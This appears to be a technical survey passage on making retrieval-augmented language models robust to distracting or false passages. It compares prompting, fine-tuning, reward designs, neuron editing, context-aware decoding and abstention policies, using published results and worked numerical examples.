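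Instructions often fail because the model cannot tell which passages are irrelevant. In Amiraz and colleagues' test of the distracting effect, all seven models misjudged the search result about the later *One Piece* dub, although the prompt told them to decline if the passage lacked the answer. Falcon-3-3B had a different problem. It often ignored the instruction to decline, regardless of what the passage contained.

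Irrelevant passages can also cause errors without supplying the wrong answer. Yoran and colleagues examined questions from Natural Questions that Llama-2-13B answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with one. The passage contained the model's wrong answer in 77% of cases when it was a low-ranked search result, but in only 37% when it was chosen at random. Telling the model not to trust irrelevant passages seems unlikely to prevent errors that it did not copy from them.

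### Worked examples can make distraction worse

Many prompts include a few worked examples to show the model what to do. Yoran and colleagues tested four versions of such a prompt on Llama-2-13B, changing only the passages in the examples. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions. The model scored 29.6% with no passages anywhere.

| Passages in the worked examples | Tested with top result | Tested with low-ranked result | Tested with random passage |
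|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 30.2% | 28.2% |
| Top results | 39.0% | 25.6% | 17.2% |
| Low-ranked results | 41.0% | 30.0% | 22.2% |
| Both kinds | 40.6% | 31.0% | 22.0% |

Examples with top-ranked passages made the model much worse at handling random passages. The passages in these examples usually contained the answer, so the examples probably taught the model to look for an answer in any passage it received. Even when the test passage was top-ranked, examples without passages worked slightly better.

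None of the prompts included an example with a completely unrelated passage, which might have taught the model when to ignore one. Llama-2-13B was also a base model, and models tuned to follow instructions may depend less on examples. Still, a builder who adds examples to a prompt should test it with bad passages as well as good ones.

### Writing a note on each passage

In 2023, Wenhao Yu and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Note, a method in which the model writes a short note assessing each passage's relevance to the question before it answers.

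*ARMOR* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which IRCoT, a method that alternates reasoning and searching, was asked when Ole Rynning's father was born. IRCoT found evidence for the correct date, 30 May 1778, but was misled by passages that gave Ole's own birth year, 1809. A note saying that a passage is about Ole and not his father could stop the model from using the wrong date.

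The same study compared Chain-of-Note with ordinary retrieval on two small models, using three sets of questions that require several facts. GPT-5 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | Chain-of-Note | IRCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 49.2% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.9% | 37.8% | 52.1% |

Chain-of-Note raised the Qwen model's score by ten points and lowered the Llama model's by four. Wang and colleagues suggest that mistakes in the notes carry over into the answer. Models this small may also write poor notes, so the results are weak evidence about larger models. However, in TREK, newer and larger models gained no clear benefit from a similar method that extracted evidence from each page before answering.

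Chain-of-Note lowered Qwen3-1.7B's exact-match score from 31.4% to 9.0%, probably because it made the answers wordier. Tests of the method should extract the final answer before scoring.

### Training on good and bad passages

Yoran and colleagues argue that language models handle retrieved passages badly partly because they have not trained on them. Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. They built the examples for Natural Questions as follows:

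1. Take questions with known answers, and keep those that a strong model can answer without retrieval. They used a version of GPT-3 for this.
2. For each question, choose one of three passages with equal probability: the top Google result, a low-ranked result (ninth on average), or the top result for a different question.
3. Put the passage before the question and train the model to give the correct answer, whichever passage it received.

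The first step is meant to avoid teaching the model to invent facts. If the answer is in neither the passage nor the model's parametric knowledge, training rewards guessing. The safeguard is imperfect because GPT-3 could answer some questions from its parametric knowledge that the smaller Llama-2-13B could not.

For multi-step questions, GPT-3 also wrote the intermediate questions and answers. Where a dataset supplied intermediate answers, the researchers discarded any solution that did not contain them. For other datasets, they kept a solution only if five attempts all led to the correct final answer. In a manual check, about 90% or more of the solutions were sound.

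The training sets contained 1,000 examples from Natural Questions, 1,539 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1,584 from StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need unstated reasoning steps. The researchers trained a separate model on each, using a form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Each run took at most three and a half hours on one GPU.

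The next table averages the scores over the three datasets. The model trained without passages scored 48.7 when it was also tested without them.

| Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained on top results | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top result | 58.2 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| Low-ranked result | 48.1 | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Random passage | 46.0 | 45.3 | 48.4 |

After training on the mixture, the model did almost as well with a random passage (48.4) as the other model did with no passage (48.7), and it kept the full benefit of good passages. But compared with training on top results alone, the mixture added about three points on random passages and less than half a point on the others. A retriever's mistakes usually look more like low-ranked results than random passages. In practice, most of the gain may therefore come from training on search results, even only the top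 ones, which already include some distractors.

Training improved the use of passages more than increasing the model's size did. With the top Google result on Natural Questions, the trained 13-billion-parameter model scored 45.7%, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 without this training scored at most 42.4%. Without passages, the larger model scored higher, at 38.4% to 34.1%.

The training transferred only partly to new kinds of question. On Bamboogle, a small set of multi-step questions, a model trained on the other two multi-step datasets with a mixture of passages scored 43.6 when given random passages. A model trained with top results alone scored 38.4, but the untrained model scored 47.4 with no passages.

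The method has also done little for newer models. Kim and Park (2026) used it as a baseline on seven datasets in *SCoNE*. Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose from 55.14% to 55.16%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's fell from 54.8% to 53.7%. These models were instruction-tuned, whereas Yoran and colleagues started from a base model. Instruction tuning may already teach much of what the method was meant to add.

### Training on hard distractors

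If random passages are too easy, the obvious next step is to train on the passages most likely to mislead the model. Amiraz and colleagues collected these from several sources:

- Ordinary search, with and without a reranker.
- A modified search that subtracts the answer's vector from the question's, so that it finds passages about the right topic that are further from the answer.
- Passages written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that discuss a related topic, describe a hypothetical case, deny a wrong answer or present one as uncertain.

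One training set paired each of 800 questions from Natural Questions with five passages. Half of the prompts contained a relevant passage and the four most distracting ones available, while the other half contained only the five most distracting. The target was always the correct answer, so in the second half the model had to learn to answer from memory.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the model on the ordinary top five search results, with or without reranking. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on other questions from Natural Questions.

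| Training passages | Accuracy without a gold passage | Accuracy with a gold passage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| Search results | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| Reranked results | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| Hard distractors | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

Training on hard distractors improved on the untrained model in both situations. Compared with training on search results, it gained 11.0 points when the gold passage was missing but lost 2.6 when it was present. The better choice therefore depends on s, the share of questions with a gold passage in the prompt. The two methods have equal overall accuracy when

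62.4s + 21.0(1 − s) = 59.8s + 32.0(1 − s)

This gives s = 11.0/13.6, or about 0.81. Training on hard distractors works better if the retriever succeeds less often than that, and ordinary search results work better if it succeeds more often.

However, that calculation is too favourable to hard distractors. The published scores imply that about half the test prompts were built the same way as the hard training prompts. A real system would receive ordinary search results, and the paper's appendix lists the scores for these separately.

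| Training passages | Search results, no gold | Search results, with gold | Search results, overall | Hard prompts, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.3% | 60.1% | 48.2% | 31.0% |
| Search results | 10.0% | 66.9% | 54.9% | 39.1% |
| Hard distractors | 16.7% | 61.1% | 51.8% | 47.6% |

On ordinary search results, training on hard distractors raised the score by only 6.7 points when the gold passage was missing and lowered it by 5.8 when it was present. The break-even value of s, the share of prompts with a gold passage, therefore falls to about 0.54. The actual share was about 0.79, so ordinary training scored three points higher overall. The gain without a gold passage is probably smaller here because retrievers tend to miss the gold passage on obscure questions, whose answers the model is less likely to know. In many of the hard prompts, by contrast, the researchers had deliberately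 left out the gold passage, even for easy questions.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern on ordinary search results from the three other datasets, although the differences were sometimes under a point. On two of the four datasets, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B did better with hard-distractor training. Combining ordinary and hard prompts in one training set might give a better balance, but the study did not test this.

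The test prompt instructed the model to answer based on the passages, so high accuracy without a gold passage means that the model answered from memory anyway. This is useful in a general assistant but a fault in a system that must support every answer with a source.

### Choosing the training data

Jin and colleagues compared training Gemma-2-9B on 50,000 examples from a single dataset with training it on the same number drawn equally from four: Natural Questions, conversations about Wikipedia topics, fact checking and exam questions. The mixture worked better on HotpotQA, which was not in the training data.

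The retriever used for training also affected how well the model adapted to other retrievers. A model trained on passages from the keyword method BM25 adapted better to the retriever Contriever, while one trained on e5's passages adapted better to BGE. The researchers suggest that similar retrievers return similar distractors. Training on passages from both BM25 and e5 gave the best results with all four retrievers, including the two not used in training. Builders who expect to change their retriever therefore have reason to train on results from more than one.

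Training with the maximum of 40 passages per prompt worked better than training with 10, 20 or a varying number, even when the model later received fewer. Longer prompts take more compute to train on, so using 40 may not be worthwhile for a system that will only use five.

### Does the model need to judge relevance explicitly?

The training methods described so far reward only the final answer, so the model must learn to ignore distractors without being shown which passages they are. Another approach trains the model to identify the relevant passages before it answers. Researchers disagree about whether this is worth the extra data and computing.

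Shen and colleagues conclude that explicit judgement can be unnecessary. They define a robust model as one that gives the correct answer when the context contains it and otherwise behaves as if there were no context:

p_robust(a | q, c) = p(a | q) when context c does not contain the answer

The score of a model trained and tested without retrieval is a natural target for a model that receives only distractors.

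The researchers trained five open models with 7 to 33 billion parameters, with distracting contexts in 0%, 20% or 50% of the training examples. The distractors came from the top ten search results. At 50%, the models came close to the target on general-knowledge, product and science questions. They did not lose accuracy on gold passages, although only half of their training examples contained one. They remained vulnerable to distractors on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, and on questions that depend on an earlier conversation.

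These results show that training on answers alone can be enough for simple questions. The study did not train any model to make explicit judgements, so whether they would add anything remains untested. Its main tests also gave the model either gold or distracting context, so the model rarely had to choose between them.

Jin and colleagues compared the two approaches. In the implicit version, the model learned to give only the answer when shown the question and passages. In the explicit version, it learned to first write a paragraph identifying the relevant passages, using training examples written by Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both versions improved on the chat models, and the explicit version consistently did better than the implicit one on five datasets that were not in the training data.

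However, the explicit version had two other advantages. It wrote more text before answering, which can help a model reason whether or not it judges relevance, and it learned from a stronger model's reasoning. A fair control would train on paragraphs of the same length, written by the same stronger model, that do not assess the passages.

### Rewarding the model for finding evidence

Lee and colleagues present stronger evidence for explicit judgement. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes several attempts at a question and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess receives the same reward as a correct answer based on the right evidence.

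The *rationale-aware reward* (RARE) rewards the model for its evidence as well as its answer. While reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases useful information into a marked reference section. A judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compares this section with the known useful information and gives a reward if they match. If the answer and the evidence each earn one point, a correct answer with the right evidence scores 2, while a correct guess based on a distractor scores 1.

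The training data, NoisyInstruct, contains questions alone and questions with a hint, a distractor or both. The next table gives harmonic-mean scores on the 11 NoisyBench datasets with hard distractors.

| Model | No change | Prompting | Supervised training | Answer reward | Answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
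| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The evidence reward raised each model's score by about two points. During training, it also reduced the share of reasoning that distractors had misled, which supports the researchers' explanation of why it works.

The results on the three retrieval datasets are less convincing. These are ordinary averages over SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue, again with hard distractors.

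| Model | No change | Prompting | Supervised training | Answer reward | Answer and evidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

The evidence reward still raised the two Qwen models' scores by about two points, but it lowered the DeepSeek model's by more than three. For the largest model, prompting did nearly as well as the best training method, although it had barely changed that model's average over all the tasks.

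Supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce written answers, cut Qwen3-30B-A3B's overall score by a third. Lee and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, where new training overwrites earlier abilities. The model's score on competition mathematics with hard distractors fell from 55.3 to 30.6, which fits that explanation.

This seems to contradict the gains that Yoran, Jin and Amiraz obtained from supervised training, but they trained models mainly to answer questions from passages and then tested them on similar tasks. Lee and colleagues used general-purpose training data on models that already reasoned step by step, then tested them on tasks ranging from mathematics to customer service. Their result is a good reason to check a fine-tuned model's other abilities, but it does not show that training on mixed passages fails for a system with one narrow job.

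The dispute over explicit judgement also seems to reflect differences between tasks. Training on answers alone seems sufficient for short factual questions with simple contexts. Explicit judgement looks more useful when a model must combine or choose between many passages, which is also where Shen and colleagues found weaknesses. A builder could reasonably start with answer-only training and add evidence labels if distractors still lower accuracy when the gold passage is present.

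### Training several skills separately

ARMOR extends the idea of rewarding intermediate steps. Wang and colleagues divide robustness into three skills, each with its own reward: deciding whether to search, judging the retrieved documents and answering despite the noise.

The reward for the search decision depends on whether the model can answer that part of the question without searching:

| | Model searches | Model does not search |
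|---|---|---|
| Its unaided answer is wrong | +1 | −1 |
| Its unaided answer is right | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A missed search costs more than an unnecessary one. To judge a document, the model labels it as golden, inconsequential or irrelevant, and receives the reward

r = tanh(6m)

where m is the probability it gave the correct label minus the highest probability it gave a wrong one. If it gives the correct label 0.6 and the closest wrong label 0.3, then m is 0.3 and the reward is about 0.95. If the figures are 0.40 and 0.45, the reward is about −0.29. A near miss therefore costs less than a confident mistake. For the third skill, another language model scores the answers.

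Training on all three rewards at once can give the model conflicting signals, so ARMOR trains one skill at a time. A scheduler favours the skill whose reward has recently changed most. Before this stage, the model learns the required format and the basic steps from about 5,000 worked solutions.

With Qwen3-1.7B, ARMOR answered an average of 63.9% of questions correctly across three datasets, compared with 49.2% for Chain-of-Note and 38.9% for ordinary retrieval. With Llama-3.2-3B, it reached 62.5%, ten points above IRCoT.

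Most of that advantage came from 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which supplied the training questions. ARMOR led the best alternative on 2WikiMultiHopQA by 15.5 points with Qwen and 13.3 with Llama, but its leads were only 2.3 and 6.8 points on HotpotQA, which supplied none of the training questions. Like the training datasets, HotpotQA consists of multi-step questions about Wikipedia, so ARMOR could transfer even less well to medical records or company documents.

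ARMOR also provides some evidence in the dispute over explicit judgement. After standard reinforcement learning with a reward only for the answer, Qwen3-1.7B scored 52.1%, no better than the 52.2% it had scored before reinforcement learning. ARMOR's training scored nearly 12 points higher than answer-only training, but that gain reflects the scheduling and other changes as well as the rewards for intermediate skills, since teaching the three skills in a fixed order lowered the score to 33.5%.

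### Changing a small set of neurons

Two methods from 2026 look for the *neurons* (individual units inside a model's MLPs) that process retrieved passages, and change mainly those. They aim to make the model better at using the context, whereas masking intrusion heads blocks attention to it.

Kim and Park's method, SCoNE, requires no training. It runs the model on 100 HotpotQA questions, each with two gold passages and eight distractors, and gives every neuron an attribution score:

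Attr = (v_with − v_without) × ∫ (∂P/∂v) dα

Here v_without and v_with are the neuron's activations without and with the passages, and P is the probability of the correct answer. The integral averages the neuron's effect on P as its activation moves from v_without to v_with. A high score means that the passages changed the neuron's activation in a way that raised P.

Some neurons may respond to any passage, so SCoNE also measures how much each neuron's score varies between questions. It selects the five of Llama-3-8B's 458,752 neurons that most often rank highly on both measures, and multiplies their weights by seven.

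This raised Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on seven datasets from 55.1% to 58.9%, and Qwen-2.5-7B's from 54.8% to 55.7%. The neurons found with HotpotQA questions therefore helped on other datasets, but much more in Llama-3-8B than in Qwen-2.5-7B. The next table separates Llama-3-8B's results by whether any retrieved document contained the answer.

| Dataset | Answer retrieved: before → after | Answer not retrieved: before → after |
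|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 78.0% → 82.0% | 4.4% → 6.8% |
| SciQ | 73.6% → 78.0% | 8.4% → 8.0% |
| HotpotQA | 72.8% → 79.5% | 15.2% → 19.6% |

The gains were larger when the passages contained the answer, so SCoNE seems to help mainly by making the model better at finding evidence among distractors. It does less to help the model rely on what it already knows when every passage is useless.

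SCoNE's measure of variation is also rather arbitrary. It compares each neuron's score with its average over the previous three questions, so the result depends on the order of the questions. Scores on Natural Questions were 1.8 to 2.9 points lower with measures that ignored the order. Kim and Park report stable results with different samples of 100 questions, but it is unclear why this measure works better.

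NeuRIT, the method in *Where Does Robustness Live?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), combines neuron selection with training. It uses attribution scores to find neurons involved in processing relevant passages, irrelevant passages or both. The initial lists for relevant and irrelevant passages each contained more than 7,000 neurons and shared 6,240. This overlap suggests that models process both kinds of text largely with the same neurons, which fits the finding in *The Intrusion Pathway* that MLPs add associated information to relevant and irrelevant words alike.

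The researchers narrowed the lists to 230 neurons and trained the model in two stages. In the first, they changed only the neurons associated with irrelevant passages, training the model to write nothing when the context was useless. In the second, they changed all three groups of neurons and the three layers where neurons associated with irrelevant passages were most concentrated. In this stage, the model learned from GPT-4.1 mini's examples to summarize only the relevant information.

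NeuRIT averaged 66.3% on seven datasets, compared with 60.1% for ordinary retrieval, and the paper also reports gains on datasets not used in training. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from choosing particular neurons, because three layers contain far more parameters than 230 neurons, and learning to summarise relevant evidence could help on its own.

Selecting better passages can help as much as training the model in a more elaborate way. PA-RAG, an earlier method that trains a model to prefer informative, robust and well-cited answers, averaged 64.2% on the same datasets. Adding a reranker raised its average to 68.0%, higher than NeuRIT's without one.

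## Deciding between the passages, the model's own knowledge and no answer

Training and prompting change how a model treats passages in general, but a system must still decide what to do when a particular passage contradicts the answer the model would have given without it. The system can follow the passage, keep the model's answer or decline to answer. The best choice depends on which source is wrong.

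| | Passage is right | Passage is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model is right | Use either | Keep the model's answer |
| Model is wrong | Follow the passage | Decline to answer |

In practice, the system can detect that sources disagree but not which one is wrong. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three kinds of conflict: between a passage and the model's own knowledge, between two passages, and within the model's own knowledge. The third kind shows up when a model answers the same question differently after a change of wording.

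Conflicts within a model's own knowledge can involve outdated facts. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four open models sometimes gave an outdated answer even though they had also learned the newer one. Putting a date at the start of the prompt led them to give the newer answer in 61 to 81% of these cases. Adding the date takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying before more elaborate methods.

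### How often models adopt a passage's error

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested six models on nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They first recorded each model's unaided answer, then supplied a document with either the correct answer or an altered one. To alter an answer, they multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

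The table covers cases where only one source was right. The first two columns of figures do not add up to 100% because models sometimes gave an answer that matched neither source.

| Model | Only the model was right: adopted the document's error | Only the model was right: kept its answer | Only the document was right: used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% |
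| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus adopted errors from retrieved passages about half as often as GPT-4o but used correct passages just as often. A model can therefore become better at rejecting false passages without ignoring true ones.

Models adopted a document's altered answer less often the further it was from the truth. They are therefore more likely to adopt a dose that is 20% too high than one that is ten times too high. Models also kept their own answer more often when they had given it a high probability, but this effect was modest. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points.

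The researchers used this link to build a simple correction. The system answers once with the document and once without it, then keeps the answer whose tokens have the higher average probability. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 69.3%. Because probabilities follow different patterns with and without a document, they also tried comparing each answer's percentile among answers produced in the same way, which raised accuracy to 75.4%.

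The correction also made GPT-4o reject more correct documents. The paper reports both kinds of error as shares of all cases. Counting only the cases where each error was possible, GPT-4o adopted the false answer about 21% of the time, down from about 61%, but rejected the correct document in favour of its own wrong answer about 17% of the time, up from about 4%.

All six models are now old, but the RAGSTRESS results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B showed that newer ones still differ widely. *DenialRAG* (2026) suggests that stronger models may do more to check retrieved claims against their own knowledge. However, *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini also lost some correct answers when given distractors. The prompt told the models to use only the references, so some of that loss may come from following instructions.

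### Context-aware decoding

A developer with access to a model's logits can change the balance as the model writes. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding* (CAD), which was meant to cure under-reliance. For every possible next token, it computes

new logit = (1 + α) × (logit with the passage) − α × (logit without it)

When α is 0, this is ordinary decoding. A larger α gives more weight to whatever the passage changed.

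Suppose a user asks who coaches the Riverton Hawks, the invented club from the earlier example, and the model is choosing between two tokens, "Lopez" and "Field". Lopez is the right answer, but the model learned about the club when Field was coach. A passage announces Lopez's appointment. With α = 1, the logits are:

| Stale knowledge, good passage | Without passage | With passage | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
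| Lopez (right) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 |
| Field (wrong) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| Probability of Lopez | 12% | 45% | 83% |

The passage alone was not quite enough to change the answer, but CAD amplified its effect and corrected the error. Now suppose the model already knows about Lopez, and the passage is a distractor about the youth team, which Field coaches.

| Current knowledge, distractor | Without passage | With passage | CAD |
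|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez (right) | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2 × 2.0 − 3.0 = 1.0 |
| Field (wrong) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2 × 1.8 − 1.0 = 2.6 |
| Probability of Lopez | 88% | 55% | 17% |

The model would have answered correctly despite the distractor, but CAD makes it answer wrongly. The numbers are the same as before with the names swapped, so the formula could not have helped in one case without hurting in the other.

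The main test of CAD, NQ-Swap, could not reveal this weakness. It replaces the answer in a document with a random name and counts that name as correct, so a model scores well by following a false document. CAD raised the NQ-Swap score of LLaMA-30B, an early open model, from 9.6% to 37.7%. It also raised the model's score on the unaltered questions from 23.8% to 34.0%, so CAD did help that model use genuine evidence.

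Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model twice, once with the passages and once without, but the run without them is short. The formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) gives about 7% more computation than ordinary decoding for a 30-token question with 1,000 tokens of passages and a 50-token answer.

### Adjusting the strength for each token

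A fixed α applies the same correction whether or not the passage conflicts with the model's own knowledge. *AdaCAD* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) instead sets α separately for each token, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's predictions with and without the passage. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B.

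| Test | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 47.8% | 77.9% | 62.3% |
| Natural Questions | 44.6% | 36.0% | 45.5% |
| TriviaQA | 85.7% | 40.2% | 82.5% |
| HotpotQA | 51.4% | 39.5% | 50.5% |

AdaCAD avoided most of CAD's losses on ordinary questions but gained less on NQ-Swap. It still cannot protect a correct answer from a false passage, because the divergence that sets α measures how much the passage changes the model's predictions, not which prediction is right. A persuasive distractor changes the predictions a lot, so it gets a large α.

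Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, put these methods into one formula. Let L be the right answer's lead over a wrong one, measured in logits. Then

L = (1 − τ) × (lead without the passage) + τ × (lead with the passage)

A τ of 0 ignores the passage, a τ of 1 gives ordinary decoding, and a τ of 1 + α gives CAD. In the youth-team example, the lead is 2.0 without the passage and 0.2 with it, so CAD's τ of 2 gives a lead of −2.0 + 0.4 = −1.6. Protecting the model's knowledge requires a τ below 1, but CAD and AdaCAD never set it that low.

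Their own method, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), can move in either direction. It compares the highest probability that the model gives any token with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, τ rises above 1. If not, τ falls below 1. The divergence again sets the size of the change. The researchers tested it on questions sorted by what each model knew, with these results for Llama-3-8B:

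| Situation | Ordinary decoding | CAD | AdaCAD | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, passage right | 59.5% | 21.8% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Model right, passage wrong | 4.5% | 0.8% | 3.3% | 33.3% |
| Both right | 64.8% | 21.3% | 48.5% | 76.8% |

CAD scored low partly because its answers were badly formed. It lost over 40 points even when both sources were right, because it often made Llama-3-8B keep copying from the passage after giving the answer. It made Qwen2.5-7B stop too early, so that "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander". The test required an exact match, so it counted both kinds of answer as wrong.

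ARR's gains were smaller on the other three models, which kept a correct answer only 16 to 23% of the time when given a false passage. Those models also became two to four points worse at using correct passages, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on Natural Questions fell from 60.4% to 48.4%. The method relies on the model's confidence, which a clear but false passage can raise as a true one can.

### A theory of benefit and detriment

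Xu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, attempt to derive when a passage helps. They treat the model's prediction as a mixture over hidden "concepts", roughly the topics or patterns that the text might be following. One concept, z*, comes from the retrieved passages, and the others, z, come from the model's own knowledge. The balance between them depends on

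KL(p_R ‖ p(r | z)) − KL(p_R ‖ p(r | z*))

Here r is a retrieved passage, p_R is the pattern of language in the retrieved passages, and p is the model's own. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The researchers call the first term the *benefit*, because passages far from what the model knows can add more. They call the second the *detriment*, which is large when the model's predictions still differ from the passages after the model has taken up their concept. They interpret this as resistance from conflicting knowledge.

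A system cannot compute these terms directly, so the paper derives an approximate test from three next-token predictions: the model's with passages, the model's without passages, and one that represents the passages alone. If the prediction with passages is closer to the passages-only prediction than to the one without passages, the benefit outweighs the detriment.

Suppose the probabilities for "Lopez" and "Field" are 70% and 30% with passages, 20% and 80% without, and 90% and 10% from the passages alone. Adding the differences for the two names, the probabilities with passages are 0.4 away from those of the passages alone and 1.0 away from those of the unaided model. They are closer to the passages, so the system uses the token it would produce with passages. This method, Tok-RAG, generates text with and without passages in parallel and applies the test only where the tokens differ. It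 needs no extra training, and the paper reports that it outperformed methods that do.

The theory's weak point is that its definition of benefit can count a false passage as beneficial. A false passage is also far from the model's own knowledge, and if the prediction moves towards the passage, it passes the test. If the names in the example were swapped so that the passages wrongly favoured Field, the distances would be the same. The test can therefore detect a false passage only if the prediction does not move towards it.

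### Deciding whether to retrieve

Another way to avoid distractors is to retrieve only when passages are likely to help. In 2023 Akari Asai and colleagues introduced Self-RAG, which trains a model to write special tokens as it answers. The model uses some of these tokens to request a search and others to rate whether the passages are relevant and support the answer. ARMOR's reward for search decisions has a similar aim.

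Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested how well a system can predict the benefit in advance. They defined the gain from retrieval as

gain = log(answer quality with passages / answer quality without them)

A positive gain means that the passages helped. On HotpotQA, more than 30% of questions had a negative gain. The researchers then measured the correlation between predicted and actual gains for methods that use increasing amounts of information:

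| What the predictor uses | Correlation with the actual gain |
|---|---|
| Statistics about the question's words | At most 0.14 |
| Question and passages, with a trained model | 0.12 to 0.50 |
| The answering model's internal state before it writes | 0.35 to 0.61 |
| Question, passages and both finished answers | 0.45 to 0.89 |

The question's wording was almost useless for prediction. Every better method needed the retrieved passages, so the search must still be run before these methods can be used to decide whether the model should see its results.

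The researchers used the predictions to choose between answers with and without passages. This table gives the average score from a GPT-4o judge, on a scale of 0 to 100, for Falcon-3-10B with the keyword retriever BM25.

| Strategy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use passages | 38.0 | 31.7 | 62.3 |
| Always use passages | 47.7 | 52.5 | 76.4 |
| Choose from the internal state | 50.1 | 52.8 | 78.1 |
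| Choose by comparing both answers | 49.6 | 53.3 | 77.8 |
| Perfect choice | 55.8 | 58.7 | 82.1 |

Using passages selectively gained at most 2.4 points over always using them, while perfect choices would have gained six to eight. With a stronger retriever, the gain was usually smaller, and choosing based on the model's internal state sometimes did slightly worse than always using passages. A builder with a good retriever may therefore gain little from adding this selection step.

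Predictors trained on fixed datasets can also miss the need for current information. A model may be very confident about who coached a club when its training data ended. For questions about office holders, prices or laws in force, always retrieving is safer than relying on the model's confidence.

### When to decline

If neither the passages nor the model's own knowledge is reliable, the system should decline to answer. We can judge how well it does this by its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and its *selective accuracy*, the share of those answers that are right. Declining more often lowers coverage and should raise selective accuracy, if the system declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong.

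A system can use both the sufficiency of the passages and the language model's confidence to decide whether to answer. In *Sufficient Context*, a simple statistical model predicts errors from a sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence rating, and the system declines to answer when the predicted risk is too high. Among the questions answered, this raised accuracy by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma models. Sufficiency alone would not be enough, since language models often answer correctly even when the passages are insufficient.

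Suppose 100 questions fall into these groups:

| Passages | Reader | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Confident | 50 | 46 (92%) |
| Sufficient | Unsure | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Insufficient | Confident | 15 | 9 (60%) |
| Insufficient | Unsure | 20 | 4 (20%) |

The best policy depends on c, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one. The last three columns use the same score that was used to choose k, which is correct answers minus c times wrong answers.

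| Policy | Coverage | Selective accuracy | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100% | 68% | 68 | 36 | −92 |
| Decline only if insufficient and unsure | 80% | 80% | 64 | 48 | −16 |
| Decline whenever insufficient | 65% | 85% | 55 | 45 | 5 |
| Answer only if sufficient and confident | 50% | 92% | 46 | 42 | 26 |

In general, a system should answer when the probability p of being right satisfies

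p > c / (1 + c)

The threshold is 50% when c = 1 and 83% when c = 5. If declining also has a penalty a, such as a delay, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c).

Wang, Ma and Kumar (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, split up to 200 retrieved Wikipedia pages into groups and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Pro one group at a time, starting with the highest-ranked. The model either answered or reported that the answer was missing, in which case it received the next group. Smaller groups contain fewer distractors, but the model may have to reject more groups before it reaches the right page. Groups of about 60 pages gave the best balance on Natural Questions.

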